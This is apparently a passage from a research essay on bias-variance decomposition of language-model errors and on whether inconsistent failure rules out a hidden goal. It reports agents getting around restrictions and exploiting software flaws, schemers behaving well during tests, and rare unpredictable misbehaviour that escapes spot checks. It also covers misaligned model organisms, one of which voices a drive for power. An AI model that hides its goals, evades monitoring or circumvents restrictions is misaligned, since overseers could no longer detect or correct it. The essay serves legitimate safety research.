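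| Largest cluster of meanings | Group answers that mean the same and pick the largest group | Not if groups tie | Yes, in various wordings |
| Mean vector of test results | Write 1 for each test passed and 0 for each test failed, and average over runs | Yes, for a given set of tests | Only if every run has the same results |

### The average of accepting and resisting

Suppose we ask a model many times whether it would accept a shutdown, and it accepts in half of its answers and resists in the other half. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each answer's embedding has only three numbers, for topic, position and tone. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and none of those numbers has such a clear meaning. An accepting answer has the embedding (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), and a resisting answer (0.8, −0.36, 0.48).

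The mean embedding is (0.8, 0, 0.48), which lies halfway between the two positions and represents neither. The text closest to it might be a noncommittal remark about shutdowns, which the model never wrote. The variance is $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$.

Suppose another model always accepts, but half of its answers are formal (tone 0.48) and half are chatty (tone −0.48). The variance is $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$, nearly twice as high, although the model never changes its position. An embedding model doesn't necessarily place answers that differ in position farther apart than answers that differ in tone.

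This matters for the open-ended safety questions, where Hägele and colleagues found that the embedding variance of the final answers usually increased with reasoning length. Part of the increase may be harmless if longer reasoning also leads to longer answers, which leave more room for rewording.

The paper says that bias is "not well-defined" in this setting and calls its analysis an initial exploration. We could impose a definition by embedding a reference answer that accepts the shutdown. But if the reference answer has a formal tone, the model that always accepts has a bias of 0.23, because its tone is neutral on average. Half of its error would then count as bias and half as variance, even though it takes the right position every time.

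### Typical samples and average programs

The most typical sample is at least something the model wrote. But in the shutdown example, 15 accepting and 15 resisting answers all tie for most typical, and one extra answer on either side would make that side's answers the most typical.

Bias and variance also no longer always add up to the error. Suppose the target is an accepting answer and half the samples resist. The squared distance between the two positions is $0.72^2 \approx 0.52$, so the average error is 0.26. If the most typical sample accepts, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.26, which add up to the average error. If the most typical sample resists, the bias is 0.52 and the variance is still 0.26, so their sum is three times the average error. Using the largest cluster of meanings has the same problem, because it is the most common answer after grouping.

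For code, Hägele and colleagues average each test's results across runs. Suppose a task has three tests and every run fails exactly one of them, each equally often. The mean vector is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), but a run can only pass or fail a test. Rounding the mean gives (1, 1, 1), the result for a program that passes all three tests, which no run produced.

The choice of tests affects how much each task counts. The vector includes tests that the program passed before the repair, and the task's error is an average over all its tests. A task with one failing test among 100 therefore contributes a hundredth as much error as a task whose single test fails. Two programs with different bugs count as identical if they fail the same tests.

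### A distribution as the centre

Gruber and Buettner avoid averaging texts. Their decomposition starts from a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two outputs are. If a model's outputs follow a distribution $P$ and the reference answer is $y$, the kernel score is

$$S_k(P, y) = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent samples from $P$. Lower scores are better. The score falls when samples resemble the reference more, and rises when they resemble one another more.

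The distribution itself may also vary, for example because researchers train several models. Write $\bar{P}$ for the average of these distributions and $Q$ for the distribution of reference answers. The average score then splits exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_k(P, Y)] = \underbrace{-\|Q\|_k^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\|\bar{P} - Q\|_k^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|P - \bar{P}\|_k^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

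Here $\|\cdot\|_k$ is a measure of size based on the kernel. The central prediction is $\bar{P}$, a distribution over texts. In the shutdown example, it is "accept half the time, resist half the time", which describes the model's behaviour accurately but isn't an answer the model could give.

This variance measures differences between distributions, not between answers. In their image experiments, Gruber and Buettner trained 20 models on separate data sets, so the distribution changed from model to model. With one model and one fixed prompt, the distribution stays the same, so the variance is 0 however much the answers differ.

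To recover the scatter between answers, we can treat each answer as its own distribution, with all the probability on that answer. If every output has a similarity of 1 to itself, then

$$\text{variance} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')], \qquad \text{bias} = 1 + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,y)].$$

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they take the same position and 0 otherwise. For the model that accepts half the time, bias and variance are both 0.5, so the variance share is 0.5. If we instead score the whole distribution of the same answers, the bias is still 0.5 but the variance share is 0.

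The first formula also shows that we can calculate variance from the similarity of pairs of samples, without defining a centre. The same is true of embedding variance, which equals half the average squared distance between two samples. Both bias and variance depend on the choice of kernel.

Low variance can accompany serious failure. When Gruber and Buettner reduced images of the digit 0 to about 1% of each training set, the models failed to learn the digit properly. This failure appeared only in the bias, while the variance kept falling. In a test of speech generators, the models produced a narrower range of outputs for the sentences they handled badly than for the others.

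### Measuring spread by meaning

Semantic entropy measures spread without a central prediction. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They sample several answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" therefore belong together. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

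$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

A second version weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them. For the model that accepts a shutdown half the time, the result is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For the model that always accepts but varies its tone, it is 0, so harmless rewording no longer raises the result.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For entropy based on exact wording, the figure was 69%. So grouping by meaning removes a good deal of irrelevant variation. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address such errors. Semantic entropy has no bias term, so it can't be used to calculate the share of error due to variance.

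It also depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. Graham and colleagues use a looser rule that separates two answers only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both, which would put the year and the date together.

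Longer texts can also differ in what they mention without contradicting each other. When Farquhar and colleagues resampled sentences from biographies, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession. They therefore broke each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the model's answers.

Later methods allow partial similarity. Kernel Language Entropy, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, counts whether two answers imply each other in both directions, one or neither. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are partly similar because only the second implies the first. The method then scales the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix to add up to 1 and takes their entropy. For two equally common answers with similarity $s$, these eigenvalues are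 $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 if $s = 0$, 0.56 if $s = 0.5$ and 0 if $s = 1$.

Somebody still has to decide how similar two positions are. *SAGE* (2026) makes part of that decision explicit, as a constant between 0 and 1. At 0, responses with different final answers count as completely dissimilar, and at 1, only the resemblance between their texts matters. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups embeddings using a threshold that adapts to their density, and a higher threshold gives broader groups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups embeddings, but builds each group around a typical sample. A model that switches between two positions then has, in effect, two centres instead of one.

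### The level of description

Actions raise the same problem, since two runs can differ in every command and still take the same kind of action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data without the required token or fee, and using link shorteners to get around a web tool's limits.

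These failures differ in the exact action taken, but most of the categories agree in kind, because the last two involve getting around a restriction and the first arguably does too. The broader label "unintended action" covers all four, but that agreement is uninformative because Anthropic selected the cases for being unintended.

The cases come from different tasks, so we can't calculate a variance share for them. But suppose an agent meets the same restriction in ten runs, and the right response is to stop and report it. The agent does this once. In the other nine runs it gets around the restriction, using one method four times, another three times and a third twice. No two of these runs use exactly the same commands.

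| What counts as the same response | Group sizes | Brier share | Log-loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind (got around the restriction or stopped) | 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Same method | 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Same commands | Ten groups of 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The log-loss shares use the same tiny constant as Hägele and colleagues. Under log loss, failures in the same runs look almost entirely consistent in the first row and almost entirely erratic in the last.

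The Brier share has a narrower range. If a fraction $r$ of responses are right, the share is $r$ when all failures form one group. It approaches $(1+r)/2$ as the groups become so small that two failures almost never fall in the same one. For an agent that is never right, regrouping the failures can therefore move the share from 0 to nearly 0.5.

Benchmarks fix the level of description in advance. The answer options of a multiple-choice question define the groups, and pass-or-fail scoring puts every failure into one group. For open-ended text and actions, researchers have to choose the level themselves, and if they choose after seeing the runs, they can make the same failures look consistent or erratic. The choice should follow from the question they are asking. The first row of the table is the right one for finding out whether the agent respects restrictions, while an engineer who has to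 block each workaround needs the second.

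## Whether inconsistent failure shows the absence of a goal

Suppose an agent gets around the same restriction in each of ten runs, using different commands each time. Whether this behaviour reveals a goal depends on what it means for a system to have one. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions, and a system can meet one and fail another.

### What it means to pursue a goal

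In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by two properties, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means it keeps heading for the goal when something pushes it off course. Nagel also needed a condition to exclude a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any side by simple physics.

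Woodfield, another philosopher, held that the core of goal-directedness is wanting to achieve something. He also recognised a broader sense that covers any inner state sufficiently similar to wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole develops into a frog without anything that resembles a desire. If Woodfield is right, behaviour is only indirect evidence of a goal, however often we sample it.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned Nagel's two properties, persistence and plasticity, into measurements and applied them to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and a person following a gradient of heat. They define persistence as a system's tendency to move towards the goal more often than it would by chance. They measure plasticity by how much starting farther away lengthens the path, compared with a system that heads straight for the goal. They calculate both from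 many trajectories, so a bacterium that often drifts off course can still be persistent. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and set no cut-off.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test: we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, and ask how an agent with that utility function would behave at each level of competence. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is

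$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the predicted agent favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$, it chooses at random. MEG is the advantage of the best such prediction over a uniform guess among the $k$ available actions:

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid S)\big] - \ln \frac{1}{k}.$$

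In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

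A stricter definition requires consistent preferences. The system must rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). With two further conditions on gambles, having such preferences is equivalent to maximising the expected value of a utility function. The mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time doesn't meet this definition if it always prefers having cheese. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that a rock might seem to pursue a consistent goal but doesn't meet the definition either, because it doesn't rank all outcomes.

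Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal as "an extremely strong constraint" on a system's behaviour. This is true of a perfect utility maximiser. But persistence and MEG come in degrees, and a system could be dangerous even if it pursues a harmful end only fairly reliably.

### Six mice

We can use the mouse to compare the variance share with a measure of goal-directedness. In this table, the target is getting the cheese, each run passes or fails, and the cheese is on each side half the time.

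| Behaviour | Variance share | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | undefined (no errors) | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves towards it 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Always moves away from it | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0 |

MEG is the same for a mouse that avoids the cheese as for one that seeks it, because the cheese helps to predict the mouse's behaviour in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that would be negative for avoidance.

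For the first five mice, evidence of a goal is weakest at a share of 0.5 and gets stronger as the share moves towards 0 or 1. The mouse with a share of 0.8 usually reaches the target, which suggests that it has the right goal and pursues it imperfectly. Treating a high share as a sign that a system has no goal would misclassify this mouse.

Two mice have a share of 0. One uses the cheese's position to avoid it, while the other ignores the cheese. The share can't distinguish them because it records only that each mouse repeats its failures. The mouse that always moves left would have a MEG of 0.69 if the utility function rewarded being on the left, so MEG also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low MEG indicates a lack of evidence for a goal, and that the goal may still exist.

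### Different means, same end

If plasticity is a sign of a goal, variety in a system's methods can be evidence that it has one. Suppose an agent must not open a certain file, but it ends up with a copy in all 30 runs, using each of three methods ten times. If we score only whether the agent left the file alone, the pass rate and the variance share are both 0. If we treat each method as a different wrong answer, the variance share rises to 0.33 under the Brier score and 0.63 under log loss.

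An agent's varied methods suggest that it has a goal, even though the higher variance might suggest that it has less of one. If somebody blocks one way of getting a file and the agent switches to another, the goal of getting the file explains its behavior well. We have much less reason to think an agent has that goal if it repeats one command and stops when the command fails.

Hägele and colleagues define their measure by variance in task outcomes, which is the right choice for this purpose. Their exam answers and unit tests mostly fit this definition, since different chains of reasoning can lead to the same option and different programs can pass the same tests. Their embedding variance for open-ended answers doesn't fit it, because it also rises when a model states the same position in different words.

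A constant outcome isn't always strong evidence of a goal, though. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid with a cliff and wind. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy's MEG for the grid's actual reward each time. MEG fell as the goal became easier to reach, because more policies would have reached it anyway. By the same reasoning, consistent failure on a hard coding test is weak evidence about motives, since nearly any program would fail it.

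### Goals that lead to inconsistent results

Inconsistent failure shows the absence of a goal only if a model with a wrong goal would fail the same way in each run. In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the commenter gwern objected that "randomization is often the optimal thing" in games and other contests.

A player can pursue a clear goal as well as possible and still fail inconsistently, as in the game of matching pennies. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Against an opponent who can spot patterns, the best strategy is to show each side half the time, at random. If the target is a win, a player using this strategy wins half the time and the variance share is 0.5. If the target is the optimal mixture of moves, the player's average move matches it exactly, so the bias is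 0 and the variance share is 1.

MEG doesn't help here either, because a uniformly random policy always gets a value of 0. We can learn more by changing the game's payoffs. Suppose the matching player now wins 3 for a match on heads, but still wins 1 for a match on tails and loses 1 for a mismatch, with the opponent's gains and losses mirroring these. The matching player's best strategy is to show heads a third of the time, which earns an average of 1/3 per game against any opponent. A player who keeps tossing a fair coin is guaranteed an average of only 0. The two players behaved identically in the original game, but only the one who switched to the best strategy adapted its means to the new payoffs.

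*The Power of Noise* likewise lists game theory among the decision problems where randomising is an appropriate tool. In many other problems, the environment doesn't respond to the agent's strategy, so a random mixture of choices can't do better on average than the best single choice. Exam questions and most coding tasks are like this, so gwern's objection does little to explain the scatter in Hägele and colleagues' data. The objection matters more for negotiation, competition or evading a monitor that makes spot checks.

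An agent may also vary its actions in order to explore. Suppose ten copies of an agent each have one attempt to open a lock, with ten keys to choose from and no idea which one fits. If they all try the same key, the chance that one of them succeeds is 10%. If each picks a key at random, the chance is 65%. If we score each copy by whether it opens the lock, the random copies have a variance share of 0.1. If we score each by which key it chose, the share is 0.50 under the Brier score and 0.91 under log loss. The random copies fail in different ways, but they serve their common goal better than copies that all try the same key. For creative writing, gwern likewise wants a language model to produce different things on different runs. To calculate a variance share there, we would have to choose a target, and it would be strange to treat one poem as the ideal output.

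A system can also pursue a goal imperfectly. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A, but a model has a wrong goal that favours B. If it picks an option at random in 40% of runs and B in the rest, it answers B 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, which gives a log-loss share of 0.33. If it picks at random in 80% of runs, B falls to 40%, the other options rise to 20% each, and the share rises to 0.75.

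In this example, a higher variance share goes with weaker pursuit of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this kind of noise on their grid by varying the proportion of random moves from 10% to 90%, and MEG fell towards 0 as the proportion increased. So the variance share can track goal-directedness when random noise disrupts a fixed wrong goal. But even at a variance share of 0.75, the model chooses B twice as often as any other option, so a share well above one half doesn't rule out a wrong goal.

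### One bad goal on some of the runs

A system might do its job properly in 95% of runs and pursue the same unwanted goal, such as copying confidential files to an outside server, in the other 5%. Its pass rate is 0.95, so its variance share is 0.95 under pass-or-fail scoring and almost exactly 1 under log loss. Nearly all its error counts as variance, even though all its failures serve the same goal.

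The variance here comes from the difference between good runs and bad runs, so it is present even if the bad runs are all alike. A second system that also fails 5% of the time, but in a different way each time, has the same variance share of error under pass-or-fail scoring. The Brier score distinguishes between kinds of failure, but the share only rises from 0.95 to about 0.975. A more direct measure is the chance that two failed runs have the same outcome, which is 1 for the first system and close to 0 for the second.

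This undermines the assumption that variance-dominated failures serve no goal. Failures that differ from one another might still rarely serve a goal. But a high variance share doesn't show that the failures differ, unless successes are so rare that the mix of successes and failures can't account for the variance.

The randomising strategies make this case more realistic. If developers inspect only a small sample of runs, a system that misbehaves rarely and unpredictably is less likely to get caught than one that misbehaves every time, so varying between good and bad runs could itself serve a harmful goal.

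### Consistent failure without a goal

The opposite mistake is to treat consistent failure as a sign of a goal. RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a rock and a broken model that always gives the same output would both count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but considered the measure undefined for the rock until somebody specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with it.

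A model that answers B to every question has a variance share of 0, because it always fails the questions whose answer isn't B. Reordering the options would show whether it has a goal. If it prefers a particular wrong answer, its choice should move to that answer's new letter, but if it picks B regardless of the option's content, it will still pick B. The two cases differ in plasticity, but the variance share is 0 in both.

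Johnston, the commenter who defended the link between consistent failure and wrong goals, didn't consider such examples a strong criticism, because the paper is meant to project what happens in very capable systems, which excludes rocks. This is a fair reply about rocks, but a capable model can also have fixed habits, such as a preference for one library or a misunderstanding of one instruction. Interpreting consistent failure as goal pursuit therefore requires evidence that the system would change its methods to reach the same outcome.

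### The case for treating inconsistency as evidence

These examples don't refute Johnston's argument that a capable system with the wrong objective should usually fail consistently, so inconsistent failure is some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. In most situations, such a system can identify the action that best serves its objective and has no reason to take another. Johnston explicitly leaves out situations where randomising is at least as good as any fixed choice, so matching pennies isn't a counterexample.

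Johnston also considers a system that picks a new objective at random and then pursues it competently. This seems unstable, because the system has to remember its objective throughout its work. If it forgets, it may pick a different one and undo what it has done. A language model can easily avoid this problem within one run, since the text it has already written can record the objective. It could therefore have different goals in different runs but keep the same goal throughout each run. Hägele and colleagues didn't study whether errors within a single transcript resemble one another, so their measurements can't rule this out.

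We can write Johnston's argument as a comparison of two hypotheses. Either the system competently pursues a wrong goal, or it merely makes mistakes. After we observe varied failures,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong goal} \mid \text{varied})}{P(\text{mistakes} \mid \text{varied})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong goal})}{P(\text{mistakes})} \times \frac{P(\text{varied} \mid \text{wrong goal})}{P(\text{varied} \mid \text{mistakes})}.$$

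The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Varied failures are strong evidence against a wrong goal if this ratio is far below 1, and almost no evidence if it is close to 1.

Suppose we initially think a system is equally likely to have a wrong goal or to merely make mistakes. On a well-chosen test, we expect varied failures from 10% of systems with a wrong goal and 80% of systems that merely make mistakes. Observing varied failures then lowers the probability of a wrong goal from 50% to 11%. On a physics exam, a wrong goal may have little effect on the answers, so the percentages might be 75% and 80%. The same observation would then lower the probability only to 48%.

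Repeating a weak test doesn't necessarily produce strong evidence. If 50 sets of exam questions each gave an independent likelihood ratio of 0.94, together they would reduce the odds that the system has a goal by a factor of about 22. But the sets aren't independent, because if a system's goal gives it no reason to fail one exam, it probably gives it no reason to fail the other 49 either.

Inconsistent failure counts most strongly against a wrong goal if that goal and the right one would lead to different outcomes on the test, the system is competent enough to achieve the wrong one, and it has no reason to hide its aim. Researchers also have to compare outcomes rather than methods, and make sure that most of the variance doesn't come from successful runs. A test of whether a model prefers finishing its task to obeying a shutdown instruction could meet these conditions if the instructions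 were clear. Most of Hägele and colleagues' evidence comes from exams and coding, where a model with the kind of wrong goal that worries people would often still give right answers.

### Systems that behave well while somebody measures them

RobertM's main reply to Johnston was that deceptive schemers would look friendly during the measurements. A schemer could do the job well and make the same ordinary mistakes as other systems, so its failures would look harmless and varied. Sohl-Dickstein's view that schemers fail consistently may be true when a schemer finally acts, but the measurements are taken during the tests.

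This possibility changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose the earlier figures of 10% and 80% for the well-chosen test still hold and the starting probability of a wrong goal is again 50%, but some of the systems with wrong goals hide them. Those systems make varied mistakes 80% of the time, just like systems without a wrong goal.

| Proportion of wrong-goal systems that hide their goal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a wrong goal after varied failures | Probability of a hidden wrong goal, before and after |
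|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 11% | 0%, 0% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 36% | 25%, 32% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 48% | 45%, 47% |

The evidence mostly rules out systems that openly pursue a wrong goal. In the second row, a wrong goal becomes less likely overall, but a hidden wrong goal becomes more likely.

This helps explain why RobertM and Johnston talked past each other. RobertM asked whether the results should make anyone less worried about a misaligned superintelligence that isn't a schemer, and added that such a system had never seemed very likely. Johnston answered that the results should lower the probability of misaligned superintelligence as a whole. On these assumptions, that probability does fall in every row, as Johnston said, but it hardly changes in the last row, which represents someone who already expects most misaligned systems to hide their goals.

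Johnston complained that RobertM mostly asserted this doubt instead of explaining why the reasons for expecting consistent failure were weak. Hidden goals are one such explanation, but only to the extent that a system can recognise tests and control its behaviour in them. Evidence that models can't do this would strengthen Johnston's argument.

### Can scattered goals add up?

Sohl-Dickstein gave another reason to prefer variance to bias. If a system's unwanted goals differ between runs, the runs are less likely to work together towards a bad outcome. Suppose each of 10,000 runs can push something in the world by one unit. The total effect is 10,000 units if they all push in the same direction, but typically about 100, the square root of the number of runs, if the directions are random, because most of the pushes cancel.

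This argument works well for harms that need many runs to act together, such as slowly gaining control of an organisation. It is weaker for harms that don't cancel. If one agent deletes a company's records and another publishes a different company's secrets, both harms remain. The argument also requires goals to vary between runs, which a high variance share doesn't establish. If 0.1% of a million runs pursue the same end, their combined push is 1,000 times that of a single run, as large as the typical net push from a million runs that all push at random. With more runs, the consistent fraction has the larger effect.

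Sohl-Dickstein also expected unwanted goals to be inconsistent over time, and pointed to the finding that variance makes up a larger share of error in longer runs. But that finding comes from comparing separate runs on longer and shorter tasks. It doesn't show that a model changes its goal during a run. A model might keep one wrong goal throughout each run, even if the runs differ greatly from one another.

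In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, gwern argued that even real incoherence wouldn't protect weaker agents. Humans are less consistent than amoebas by the essay's standard, yet people routinely kill amoebas by cleaning or pouring bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Incoherence reduces the danger only if it grows fast enough to offset the growth in power, and the survey behind the essay didn't measure either rate. The example contradicts the idea that less coherent systems are less dangerous, but it is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' forecast of industrial accidents, since the amoebas are killed by accident.

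### The share and the amount

The variance share describes the composition of a system's error, and two systems with the same share can pose very different risks. A rough formula for the expected harm from $n$ runs is

$$\text{expected harm} = n \sum_j q_j h_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability of failure type $j$ in one run and $h_j$ is the harm it does. The share doesn't determine the frequency of any particular failure, and it contains no information about harm beyond the loss that the researchers chose for the test.

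RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, figures that fit one failing once in a thousand runs on every item. Variance makes up almost all of this model's error, but RobertM did not find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein did, arguing that any goal the model pursued without being trained to would differ from run to run.

Bias and variance don't show whether inconsistent failures come from a goal. In a million runs, the model fails about 1,000 times. Those failures could be 1,000 unrelated mistakes or 1,000 attempts to do the same harmful thing, and bias and variance would be the same in both cases. If they are harmful attempts and one is enough for a disaster, the chance of at least one in the first thousand runs is 63%.

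But Sohl-Dickstein has a point about harms that need several runs to fail together. If ten copies of the model check one another's work and all ten must pursue the harmful goal for it to succeed, the chance is $0.001^{10} = 10^{-30}$ if they fail independently. A model that consistently pursued the goal would defeat the same safeguard every time. So making a given kind of failure rare and independent between runs does reduce the danger, though the variance share itself does not provide this benefit.

 

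A share of 0.999 means that failures are rare on the test under pass-or-fail scoring, but not under log loss. Neither loss shows whether failures will be independent in actual use. If a cue in the shared instructions triggers the harmful goal and appears in 0.1% of jobs, the probability that all ten copies fail together is 0.001, instead of the $10^{-30}$ that independent failures would give.

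## Tests that separate noise from unstable goals

A model whose answers differ between runs might have one aim and make random slips, or it might have a different aim in each run. The variance share can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers can work out the pattern of answers a coherent agent with noisy output would give, then check whether the real answers depart from it by more than chance allows. Psychologists developed this method for people, who also change their answers when asked the same question again.

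### Noise models from human choice

In a random-utility model, each option has a value that fluctuates, and the person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow bell curves, as in a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

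Here $\mu$ is an option's average value, $\sigma$ is the size of its fluctuations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Such a person sometimes contradicts an earlier choice, but their majority choices never form a cycle. If they usually choose A over B and B over C, then they usually choose A over C.

A looser model lets the person's whole ranking change from one choice to the next, which makes majority cycles possible. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. These three rates can't add up to more than 2, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three results. Rates of 60% around the cycle contradict Thurstone's model but not the looser one, while rates of 80% contradict both. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues applied inequalities of this kind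 to human choices and found that data which had seemed to show cyclical preferences mostly fitted a mixture of consistent rankings.

Michael Birnbaum objected that choice rates alone hide too much. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the exact reverse the other half, picks each option in every pair 50% of the time. Those rates satisfy the inequality, although this person never has a consistent ranking. Birnbaum's "true and error" models add information by repeating each question within a session. In a simple version, the true preference stays fixed during the session and each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability

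$$2e(1-e),$$

whichever option the person truly prefers. Disagreement within a session measures noise, and any further disagreement between sessions comes from changes in preference.

The same design could help with language models. Suppose an agent takes the right action in 70% of decisions, so its variance share is 0.7 under pass-or-fail scoring. If it has one fixed goal and slips 30% of the time, two decisions in the same run match 58% of the time. If it never slips but has the right goal in 70% of runs and a wrong one in the rest, they always match. Researchers would have to use two different situations that test the same goal, because a model asked the same question twice can read its first answer and repeat it. This comparison isn't possible in the studies of answers, estimates and preferences below, because each question was put in a separate call. Researchers looked instead for other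 signs that noise isn't the whole explanation.

### Contradictions that are hard to excuse

A coherent agent can also vary its answers for reasons other than slips. If a question is ambiguous, the agent may interpret it differently in different runs, as happened with the unclear shutdown instructions. If the agent must choose between two options it values equally, its choice may depend on irrelevant details. Graham and colleagues designed their test to make both explanations unlikely.

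One test uses 175 short questions that are either high-stakes or have a clearly desirable answer. One question asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Models could reason first and answer in their own words. They could therefore answer that a question was unclear, and giving that answer every time would count as a consistent position.

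Each model answered every question 20 times. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups that contradicted one another. The score is the entropy of the group sizes. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible and $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ if every answer contradicts all the others.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the three commercial models that Hägele and colleagues tested, had an average entropy of about 0.06. If one answer out of 20 contradicts the rest, the entropy for that question is 0.20, so a model would average 0.06 if this happened on 30% of the questions and it never contradicted itself on the others. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

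Models fine-tuned on narrow data did much worse, scoring 0.10 to 0.85 higher than the ordinary models. The highest score, about 0.9, corresponds to roughly two and a half equally common positions per question. Safety researchers use several of these models as "model organisms", deliberately misaligned systems for studying misalignment. One of them, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on code with undisclosed security flaws, gave five incompatible identities when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself. When asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, it described a drive for maximum power in one answer and a wish to make the world better in another.

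A second model organism, trained on innocuous facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, is known for identifying itself as Hitler. Earlier researchers interpreted this as a persona. But the model was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?", which suggests that the training merely made the topic come up everywhere. The usual measure for such models, the rate of misaligned answers, would not distinguish between these explanations.

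Some of the incoherence may come from lost ability. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the insecure-code model solved 78% and a model trained to exploit scoring rules solved 74%. These two fine-tuned models were also the least coherent. Other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any accuracy. Adding written reasoning to the training data lowered the incoherence scores of three models by 0.16 to 0.33, but they still scored above ordinary models. Mixing equal amounts of harmless data into two politically slanted training sets restored coherence to its original level, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

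They also tested the judge. When it sorted the same answers again, presented in a different order, its verdict on whether a set contained one position or several matched its first verdict 92% of the time. A much smaller judge model's verdicts matched the original judge's equally often. On 87 artificial sets with known groups, the original judge made no mistakes.

Unlike the variance share, this score doesn't need an answer key and isn't divided by the error, so it doesn't rise merely because a model becomes more accurate. It is also deliberately lenient, since Graham and colleagues claim only that the contradictions in the fine-tuned models are glaring, not that the ordinary models are coherent. They acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question tends to match what developers train models to answer, which may favour the developers' own models. Twenty samples per question will also usually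 miss rare responses. A model that always said it would copy itself to outside servers would score 0, the same as one that always refused.

A smaller experiment used 20 mostly factual questions, each in three framings, for example with a promised tip, with a threat and with neither. The total entropy of the answers splits exactly into a part due to the framing and a part that remains within each framing. Wherever a model's answers varied much, the part within framings was several times larger. The fine-tuned models mostly contradicted themselves even when the prompt stayed the same, so their incoherence wasn't mainly a consistent response to cues.

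### Estimates that don't add up

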